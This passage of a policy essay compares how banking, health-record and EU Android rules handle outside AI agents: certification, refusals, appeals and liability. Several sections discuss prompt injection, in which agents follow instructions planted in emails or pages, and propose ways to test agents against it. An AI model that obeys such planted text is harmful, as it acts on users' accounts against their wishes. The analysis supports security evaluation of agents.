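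When the department issued the rules in 2020, it wrote that if a patient chooses an app to receive her records through a certified interface, the record holder generally does not need to vet the app for security. The app only receives data, so it poses little danger to the hospital's own systems. The company that runs the interface may take up to ten business days to verify that an app's developer is genuine, using the same process for everyone, and must then connect the app within five more business days. A hospital can warn the patient about an app, but the decision to use it is largely hers.

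That reasoning suits an agent that reads a patient's test results to her, but it is less convincing for one that can book appointments or change a record, because planted text could then affect other people's care.

### Bots in nursing home records

The most useful test of the health rules involved automated software, though not an AI agent in today's sense. Real Time Medical Systems analyzes nursing home records to spot patients who are getting worse. With the nursing homes' permission, it used bots to collect the records from a system run by PointClickCare, which offers competing analysis. PointClickCare began showing the bots puzzles they could not solve. It said bots slowed its system and created security risks.

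In July 2024 a federal court in Maryland ordered PointClickCare to stop blocking Real Time's bots, and an appeals court upheld the order in March 2025. The judges thought that PointClickCare was probably blocking information and that the exceptions it relied on probably did not protect it. They were not persuaded that the bots had caused the harm PointClickCare described. Unlike Amazon in its dispute with Perplexity, PointClickCare had a legal duty to share.

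Companies cannot sue under the Cures Act, so Real Time had to bring its claim under Maryland's unfair competition law. Official enforcement has been much slower. The department has received more than a thousand complaints since 2021, but its inspector general began enforcing penalties of up to $1 million per violation against technology companies and networks only in September 2023. The consequences for hospitals and doctors, mostly lower Medicare payments, came later still. The department announced a crackdown in September 2025, more than four years after the rules took effect.

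In December 2025 the department proposed further changes, known as HTI-5. They would revise the definitions of "access" and "use" to make clear that both cover automated means, including autonomous AI systems. A hospital could then not argue that the ban on information blocking protects only people who look at records themselves, but it could still use the security exception to refuse a particular agent.

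HTI-5 would also remove an exception that now lets holders refuse many outside requests to change records rather than just read them. A holder would need another exception to refuse. This is a bigger step than the definitions, because it would extend the duty to cover write access, which banks have been most determined to withhold.

### How the three systems compare

| | US banking (2024 rule, not enforced) | EU banking | US health records |
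|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before access | No license, but evidence of security and a public identity | License or registration, insurance and a certificate | No license; a quick check that the developer is genuine |
| Ground for refusal | A specific risk known to the bank | Evidence of unauthorized or fraudulent access by the company | A specific risk, with a tailored response |
| Who must show what | The third party offers evidence of security, then the bank identifies a risk | The bank has evidence and reports it | The holder meets every condition; the enforcer shows what it knew |
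| Review of a refusal | No set deadline | Immediate report to a regulator, but no deadline for its decision | Complaint to the department, often with a long wait |
| Losses | Left to existing law | The bank refunds unauthorized payments first, then recovers from the company at fault | The holder is generally not responsible for what a patient's chosen app does with her data |

Systems that check companies more thoroughly before granting access generally give data holders less room to refuse them afterward. European banks can't refuse a company because they dislike its security, but this is only because a regulator has already examined the company and an insurer may pay for its mistakes. The American banking rule didn't require a license, so it left more of the judgment to the bank. Health care is an exception, with neither a license requirement nor a broad right to refuse. This is tolerable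 mainly because patients' apps have so far read records rather than changed them.

None of these systems guarantees a quick appeal, and a startup might run out of money while it waits. The European report comes closest, because the regulator learns of the refusal at once, without a small company having to complain. A bank could easily send such a report, with its evidence, whenever it refused an agent.

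Europe also has the clearest rule on who bears losses. If someone makes an unauthorized payment through an outside company, the bank must normally refund the customer by the end of the next business day. It can then recover the money from that company if the company was at fault. The customer doesn't have to work out whether the bank or the company failed. But if her agent misled her into confirming the payment, the bank may argue that she authorized it, so the rule doesn't fully cover prompt injection.

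Almost none of these rules cover an agent that shops, reads mail and operates a phone. No regulator licenses its provider for those tasks, so shops have to rely on private companies' lists. No law specifies which commands a mail service must offer, whereas a bank or hospital has a defined set of records to share. A shop that refuses an agent doesn't have to report the refusal or restore access once the provider has fixed the problem. The provider generally doesn't have to carry insurance.

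Requiring every agent to have a license like the European one would supply some of these features, but it would be expensive. A company that wants to move money can reasonably raise €50,000 and buy insurance, but a student who runs an agent on her laptop can't. She probably wouldn't need a license to use the agent herself, since she isn't offering a service to anyone, but without one she can't get the certificate her agent needs to use the bank's interface. She would fare better under the health rules as long as her agent only read her own records.

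## Rules written for AI agents

An agent that reads a user's mail, opens her bank's app and pays a bill from her phone falls outside most of the banking and health rules. Two texts from July 2026 deal with such agents directly. On July 16 the European Commission ordered Google to open parts of Android to competing AI services, but let Google vet some of them first. On July 21 Senator Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act (S. 5051), which would give American users a right to delegate and set terms on which a platform may refuse an agent. The European decision already binds Google, while the American bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before its term ends in early January 2027.

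### What Google has to open

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is an EU law that puts special duties on the largest digital platforms, which it calls gatekeepers. Bruegel (2026) notes that these duties apply directly, without an antitrust case that could take a decade to produce a remedy. Under article 6(7), Google must give other developers free and effective access to the Android features that its own services use. The July decision specifies how this duty applies to AI. According to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), such a decision is legally binding, but it doesn't assess whether Google has broken the law and can't impose a fine.

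According to its *Alphabet specification proceedings*, the European Commission acted because about 60 percent of European mobile users have Android phones, and Google has kept many of the abilities that make an assistant useful almost entirely for its own assistant, Gemini. Users can install a competing assistant, but they can't wake it by voice or have it work in their other apps as they can with Gemini. The decision covers 11 features, and Google may set conditions for access to five of them.

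| Purpose | Feature | Can Google require certification? |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the assistant | Holding down the home button | No |
| | Saying a wake word, such as "Hey Google" | No |
| Understanding the situation | Searching data that apps store on the phone | Yes |
| | Making suggestions based on what the user is doing | Yes |
| | Live input from the microphone, camera, screen and speakers | No |
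| Taking action | Using commands that apps offer, such as "send a message" | Yes |
| | Operating other apps through their screens | Yes |
| | Changing the phone's settings | Yes |
| Computing | Using the AI models built into Android | No |
| | Installing and running other models on the phone | No |
| | Working in the background | No |

Suppose the woman with the electricity bill installs an outside agent on her Android phone. She says its wake word, and it looks for the bill in Gmail, one of the Google apps that must accept commands from other companies' assistants. Her bank can choose whether its app offers a payment command. If it doesn't, the agent could use screen automation, which means opening the app in a separate virtual window and pressing the buttons as she would, while she does something else.

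The bank has less say over screen automation than over app commands. The Commission describes app commands as tasks that both the app and the user have chosen to make available, but it mentions only the user's consent for screen automation. However, the decision puts duties on Google and none on the bank, so the bank can still demand a code before it sends money, or end a session if it thinks software is controlling it.

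Google must provide all of this free of charge, including on phones that other companies make. It can't hide access behind awkward settings or reserve it for the user's default assistant. When Gemini gets a new function within one of the 11 features, competitors must get it at the same time. Nearly all of this must work in Android 18, by August 1, 2027 at the latest. Google has another year to let several assistants listen for their wake words at once.

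### Which assistants qualify

The European Commission's draft measures of April 2026, summarized in its *DMA.100220*, would have given all apps equal access to the features. The final decision lets Google restrict five of the features to assistants that meet standards of privacy, security and integrity. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) observes that competitors need these five most, because they let an assistant understand what the user is doing and act for her. An assistant without certification therefore can't match Gemini.

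An assistant that passes becomes a "Qualified AI assistant". It may have to show advanced reasoning that lets it act on a user's wishes by itself, and it must be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", which presumably include prompt injection. Google can also require evidence that the developer is reputable. The developer might have to show that it "remains abreast of emerging AI-based vulnerabilities" and has procedures for checking how well its assistant withstands them.

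Google has to turn these phrases into criteria that are transparent, objective, precise and nondiscriminatory, and it may not add commercial conditions. It must publish draft terms for comment by February 1, 2027, and final terms by May 1, when it must also start accepting applications. It must answer each applicant within four weeks. Services that don't use AI can request the same features through a separate process.

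A developer can apply to Google or to an independent certifier. Kleidermacher and Liderman (2026), security engineers at Google, object to the second option in *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI*, writing that outside certifiers could admit an app without oversight by Google or the phone's maker. Wolters Kluwer describes Google as having considerable power over the certifiers because it approves them, can revoke certificates and appoints the body that hears appeals. Both accounts could be right if Google chooses the certifiers but can't overrule them on a particular application.

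Google can also temporarily suspend a qualified assistant, but only if it has a "consistent body of evidence" that the assistant has been engaging in practices that can cause severe and immediate harm to users. Wolters Kluwer complains that the measures don't explain how strong this evidence must be, and notes that Google's existing system for disabling harmful apps has wrongly flagged legitimate ones. But a stricter standard could leave a hijacked agent running while lawyers argued about the evidence. A better safeguard would be a short time limit on the suspension, after which Google would have to give its evidence to someone independent.

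According to Kleidermacher and Liderman, Google must also let users bypass certification and grant restricted features, such as screen automation, to any app they like. Chrome similarly lets users trust a certificate authority that the browser has rejected. The bypass matters most to people who run their own agents and will never apply for certification.

### Why Apple got a different answer

In March 2025 the Commission had ordered Apple to open iPhone features to other companies' connected devices, such as watches and headphones, and barred Apple from choosing which companies benefited. Wolters Kluwer quotes the Commission's conclusion that this choice "cannot be left to the discretion of the gatekeeper".

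Both decisions interpret the same sentence of article 6(7), which lets a gatekeeper take "strictly necessary and proportionate" measures to protect the integrity of its operating system. In the Apple case, the Commission distinguished integrity from security and privacy in general. It found that lawmakers had considered and rejected cybersecurity and data protection as further grounds for restricting access. Apple also couldn't defend a restriction by saying that outsiders were less trustworthy than Apple. The Commission called trust "a subjective assessment exclusively within the gatekeeper's control", which nobody else could verify.

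Sixteen months later, Google may ask whether a developer is reputable. Wolters Kluwer considers this a blatant contradiction, because most of the new conditions indirectly concern trust. It suggests the Commission probably thinks AI agents carry a different kind of risk from watches and headphones.

That explanation has a lot in its favor. Headphones that read messages aloud might leak them, but an agent with screen automation can also act on them. It can read a stranger's email in one app and follow the email's instructions in another, using whatever accounts are open on the phone. The apps' defenses may not help, because the agent looks to each app like its own customer. Rao, the cofounder of the security company Eydle, points out in Google's post that ordinary apps are deterministic (they respond the same way to the same input), while AI agents are not. So a reviewer who has seen an agent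 behave well can be less sure that it will keep doing so than she could be with headphones.

The different risk is a reason to examine agents more closely, but it doesn't explain why Google should write the criteria, choose the certifiers and appoint the appeal body while promoting Gemini. The reputation condition is the weakest part. An assessor can count how many planted instructions an agent obeys and check how fast its developer fixed the last serious fault. But deciding whether a company keeps "abreast" of new dangers is closer to the kind of judgment the Commission wouldn't let Apple make, and the condition favors companies with a security department over those with one good engineer.

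Apple has an interest in the case because a rule for Android could later be applied to the iPhone. In its response to the Commission's consultation on the draft measures, Apple (2026) said they would create "unjustifiable privacy and security risks". For its new version of Siri, it had proposed a "Trusted System Agent" through which other companies' assistants could work safely. According to MacRumors (2026), Apple says EU regulators rejected all its proposals. The Commission disputes that the DMA was an obstacle to the new Siri. MLex quotes a Commission official, Wezembeek, as saying that Apple "effectively wanted a regulatory holiday".

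### What the AI AGENT Act would add

The European decision requires one company to share specific features. Warner's bill would instead give users a right to delegate to an agent. A platform that refused a user's agent would then be limiting a legal right and would need a reason the law accepts. American courts have not given users that right, even in the Comet case.

The bill also provides for registration and gives agents duties. This is a fair exchange, since a platform can't check the record of an agent it can't identify. If a right to delegate also protected agents posing as people, honest providers would find it harder to earn trust.

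Platforms would have to publish their security standards, so a provider could test its agent before applying. Publication would also make it harder for a platform to invent a standard after seeing who had applied. Platforms would also have to report each time they denied an agent access. These reports would be useful mainly when read together. Suppose a platform refuses 18 of 20 agents from its competitors and 2 of 20 from its partners, although both groups did about equally well on its tests. Each refusal might look reasonable on its own, but the difference between the groups would need explaining.

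A refused provider would get time to fix the fault, which would also help show whether the refusal was a pretext. This works less well when attackers are already using the fault to steal money, because the platform then has to suspend the agent during the repair, even if the fault turns out to be small.

If the two sides still disagree, the provider could appeal to the FTC. The bill also gives certification bodies a role, so a small provider might not have to prove itself to each platform separately. TRUSTe's experience is a reason to ask who would pay these bodies and whether anyone would check their results.

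Platforms would have to treat outside agents as they treat their own, which the American banking rule did not clearly require. People will still argue about what counts as equal treatment. For example, a mail service could justify stricter storage rules for an outside agent that copies messages elsewhere, but it could not justify giving its own assistant a lower pass mark on the same prompt injection test.

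| | Android decision | AI AGENT Act |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Binding, but Google has appealed | Introduced in the Senate |
| User's part | Consents to each kind of access | Has a right to delegate |
| Security criteria | Google publishes them, for five features | Each platform publishes its own |
| Outside certifiers | Yes, approved by Google | Yes |
| After a refusal | Appeal to a body that Google appoints | Report of the denial, time to cure, appeal to the FTC |
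| Platform's own agent | Competitors get equally effective access | Equal treatment |

Self-run agents are hard to accommodate in any system based on registration. If a platform's published standards assume that a company is responsible for every agent, a student who runs her own will get little from her right to delegate. She may be better off with Android's override, which only requires her to accept the risk to her own phone. But the override wouldn't give her agent access to a shop or a bank, where a general right to delegate would be most useful to her.

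The bill doesn't settle who pays when an approved agent acts without authority, so a platform might have to admit an agent and then repay the people that agent harmed. This risk would give the platform a strong reason to write the strictest standards it could defend.

### One failed test under both systems

Suppose a company of five people makes an agent that pays household bills. In a test with 200 planted instructions, the agent follows 12, or 6 percent. The platform allows at most 5 percent, so it refuses the agent.

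On Android, the company has to show that its agent qualifies. Google, or the certifier the company chose, has four weeks to decide. The company can object that the limit wasn't in the published terms, or that the assessor treated another company more leniently. It could also object if Gemini exceeds the same limit. The Commission describes the conditions as limits on third parties, and its summary doesn't mention a test for Google's own assistant. But the conditions must not discriminate, and third parties' access must be as effective as Google's. If Gemini obeyed 15 of the same 200 instructions and so exceeded the limit, Google would struggle to defend it. This could happen, since one Gemini model came last in the contest that Dziemian and colleagues described, though a newer one has done better.

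The company would appeal to the body that Google appointed. It could also complain to the Commission, which supervises Google's program as a whole but doesn't decide individual applications.

Users could still wake the agent by voice, and it could see the screen and work in the background. But it couldn't open the bank's app and pay unless the user chose to bypass certification. A company whose agent failed the test would therefore lose most of its ordinary customers, though it would keep the most determined ones.

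Google would need different evidence to suspend an agent than to refuse it certification. The suspension rule refers to harmful practices the assistant has been engaging in, and a laboratory result may not show any. An agent that develops a fault through an update might therefore keep its access until it harms a user or Google revokes its certificate, even if the same fault would have prevented its certification. Google could avoid this in its final terms by requiring a new test after each major update.

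Under the AI AGENT Act, the dispute would begin with the platform's published standards. If they included the test and the 5 percent limit, the platform could point to the result, and the company would have to repair its agent or show that the test was faulty. If they required only that agents be "secure", the platform would find it harder to explain why 6 percent was too much. The company could also compare its result with that of the platform's own agent, as it might on Android. The platform would report the denial, the company would use the time it was given to fix the fault, and the FTC would decide any appeal. Having a public agency as the final judge is the clearest advantage of the American bill over the European decision.

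Waiting could hurt the company more than losing. Suppose it has $200,000 and spends $40,000 a month. On Android, a four-week assessment, a three-week repair and a second four-week assessment would use up about $100,000. If the company appealed after the first refusal instead, its money would last about four more months. The Commission's summary gives a deadline for assessments but none for appeals. A right to appeal to the FTC would also do little for this company if the agency took a year. The repair would therefore usually be the better choice, even for a provider that thought it had been right.

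The first applicants on Android will have an easier time. A company that applies on May 1, 2027, should know the result by May 29, about nine weeks before Google has to open the features on August 1. If the agent fails, the company could spend five weeks fixing it, go through a second assessment and still be ready in time.

### Whether open access helps attackers

Google's main objection is that the decision helps attackers. On the day of the decision, Google's *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans* argued that assistants already use Android's capabilities safely because phone makers help to vet them, and that the ruling removes this protection. Phone makers have reason to be careful about software they build into their products, but they also choose partners for commercial reasons, and they never vet a provider that none of them wants as a partner.

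Kleidermacher and Liderman make a stronger argument about live input. Google can't require certification for continuous access to the microphone, camera and screen, even though this access would be very useful to criminals who write malware. It is odd that an agent may need a certificate to change the screen's brightness but not to listen in the background. The Commission replies that outsiders get this access under the same consent and awareness conditions as Google. But a user who turns on Gemini's microphone is relying on a company she has heard of, and the same consent page may protect her less well when an unknown developer is asking.

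The override has a similar weakness. A scammer on the phone can tell a frightened customer which buttons to press, and she may give a malicious app control of her banking app. To show how common such deception is, the two engineers cite an estimate that people lost $442 billion to scams in one year. The figure shows that many people can be deceived, but not how much agents with deeper access would add to the losses, because it covers scams of all kinds.

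A one-day waiting period could make the override much safer. A scammer would have to keep his victim frightened overnight, and she might mention the call to someone. A student setting up her own agent would have to wait a day, but only once. The decision forbids unnecessary friction but leaves Google responsible for strictly necessary protections, and it seems reasonable to count a delay for uncertified apps as one of them.

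Twelve people from security companies, testing laboratories and consultancies signed Google's post, including employees of DEKRA, Applus+ and TrustCB. Their employers test or certify products, so stricter certification could bring them business. But the signatories are right that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act is in tension with the DMA, because it requires manufacturers to expose as little of a device as they can. EPICENTER's *The DMA Compliance Trap* (2026), written before the final decision, proposed giving all apps basic access and requiring certification under the Cyber Resilience Act for deep access. The Commission adopted a broadly similar scheme, but it let Google set the criteria instead of having them set by a law that applies to everyone.

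Officials have sometimes dismissed the security case too quickly. Wezembeek called it a "non-argument" because the DMA lets companies take the steps needed to protect their systems and users. That answer works only if the decision permits the specific step needed, and Google complains that it doesn't for live input. In *Consumers need not fear Google's DMA privacy claims, EU's Ribera says*, Hirst (2026) quotes the Commission's competition chief telling consumers they could be "absolutely reassured" about the data they share, but nobody can promise that about software that strangers can hijack with an email.

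Critics of the platforms also have grounds for suspicion. Colville (2026), in *Google and Apple's Anti-DMA Lobbying Strategy Goes All-in on Security and Privacy*, describes attending a Brussels panel on operating systems and secure AI, where he had hoped to hear about design choices and technical protections but did not. His complaint suggests a useful test of whether each side can name the protection it wants and explain why a milder one would fail. Google does this in its post for live input and the override, but less well for outside certifiers. It asks for the final word on each approval without explaining why the power to suspend dangerous agents quickly wouldn't be enough.

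### Criteria that two assessors would read alike

"Adequately hardened" is too vague to settle a case. In the invented test, the agent obeyed 12 of 200 instructions. If those 200 were a random sample of possible attacks, the agent's true failure rate could plausibly be from 3 to 10 percent, which is too wide a range to show whether it exceeds a 5 percent limit. With 120 failures in 2,000 attempts, the range would narrow to about 5 to 7 percent. Two careful certifiers could therefore disagree about the same agent if one used 200 attacks and the other used 2,000.

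The criteria should therefore state the number of attacks, how many tries the attacker gets, which safeguards are on, and what result is good enough. They needn't include the attacks themselves, since developers would then prepare only for those. Google could keep the attacks secret and show each rejected applicant the ones that worked.

Google also has to decide what happens when certifiers disagree. If applicants can try one certifier after another until they pass, the most lenient certifier will set the standard for everyone. Google could prevent this by making each applicant disclose earlier failures. This would be better than letting Google overrule any approval, because the rule would apply equally to all applicants and leave a record that outsiders could examine.

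The requirement for advanced reasoning has no clear connection to safety. A simple agent that can only read and pay electricity bills may be less dangerous than one that can plan a whole holiday. The Commission may have wanted to reserve powerful features for true assistants, and other services can use the separate process. But if an applicant asks for only one function, Google shouldn't be able to refuse it because its AI model lacks advanced reasoning.

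### Checking that access is equal

Even good criteria won't help a competitor if certification gives it slower or less reliable access than Gemini has. The April draft would often have required Google to open particular programming interfaces, which outside developers can call and test. Wolters Kluwer found that the final measures more often describe a result Google must achieve, and thinks these will be much harder for the Commission to enforce.

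Suppose ordering groceries takes 40 taps. If Android registers each of Gemini's taps in 0.2 seconds and each of a competitor's in 2 seconds, the order takes 8 seconds with Gemini and 80 with the competitor. The user will conclude that the competitor is slow. An investigator would have to find out whether the delay comes from Android or from the competitor's AI model, perhaps by running the same small test program with Gemini's permissions and then with a competitor's.

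The Commission's approach has some merit. A company can publish an interface that matches a legal description but hardly works, whereas a duty to achieve equal results covers delays that nobody foresaw. A list of interfaces would also be out of date by the time Android 18 appeared. The best approach would combine documented interfaces that anyone can test with a general duty that covers what they miss.

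The Commission has also reduced the number of reports that the public will automatically see. Under the draft, Google would have supplied public versions of its monthly and half-yearly reports. Now it must supply them only for the final report on each feature, unless the Commission asks for others. This was probably a mistake. Competitors who use the features every day are likely to notice unequal treatment before officials do, but they can't contradict Google's reports without seeing them.

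### Who judges the judges

Google's power to appoint the appeal body is the part of the Android decision that most needs fixing. The body's members may want Google to reappoint them, so a refused provider has little reason to believe they are honest, even if they are. The Commission could ask for fixed terms of office and published rulings when it comments on Google's draft terms in February.

Both public bodies are subject to political pressure. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, which makes it harder to assume that the agency would disregard the White House when ruling on a dispute between large technology companies. EPICENTER notes that the US government has called the EU's digital rules discriminatory and has proposed trade retaliation, so the Commission may also have reasons for leniency unrelated to security. The usual remedy is to require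 written reasons and let a court review them. Review is slow, but an agency that expects it has to be able to justify its decisions.

Google has appealed to the EU's General Court against the Android decision and a separate decision on sharing search data, as Sood (2026) reports in *Google is pushing back against opening up Android AI and Search*. An appeal doesn't by itself suspend such a decision, so Google has to keep preparing for the 2027 deadlines. The court may have to consider whether the Commission can interpret article 6(7) differently for Apple's headphones and Google's assistants.

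### Objections to equal access itself

Some opponents would reject the duty even if it came with excellent criteria and an independent judge. *Comments to the European Commission Regarding Its Proposed Measures for Interoperability* (2026), by the technology policy think tank ITIF, objects that the Commission is using Google's position in operating systems to reshape the separate market for AI assistants. ITIF sees no argument that assistants threaten Android the way chatbots threaten Google's search engine. The Commission answers that assistants are becoming a main way for people to use their phones, and that Google can use Android to decide which one they get. This seems a good reason to act early, but it rests on a forecast, and people who are happy to open an assistant as an ordinary app may never care which one the home button opens.

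Equal treatment can also make things worse for everyone. Daring Fireball's *European Commission* (2026) considers the possibility that Google will remove Gemini from the inner parts of Android in the EU, or cut its abilities to those of an ordinary app. Google would then owe its competitors much less. The article also predicts that new AI features on Android will reach Europe late or never, because Google will have to prepare them for other companies first. Some delay seems likely, but a complete withdrawal is harder to believe because Google would lose a lot by crippling Gemini for most of Europe's phone users. Still, a duty of equal treatment can't prevent a withdrawal, and a user who wants help with her bills gains nothing if her phone blocks every agent.

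Free software groups worry that the duty will reach too few people. The Free Software Foundation Europe's *DMA* (2026) asks the Commission to separate access for AI services from Google's registration program for Android developers. Under that program, which Google planned to introduce in September 2026, developers would have to sign a contract, pay a fee and prove their identity to Google before anyone could install their software. If registration applies, a person who writes her own agent could be allowed to skip certification and still need Google's permission to put the agent on a phone.

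Google has a security reason to identify app developers, since a developer who has given a real name can't as easily return under another name after spreading malware. That reason is much weaker for software that people write and install only for themselves. Exempting apps installed on a small number of devices, as Gmail does for personal use, would address most of FSFE's concern.
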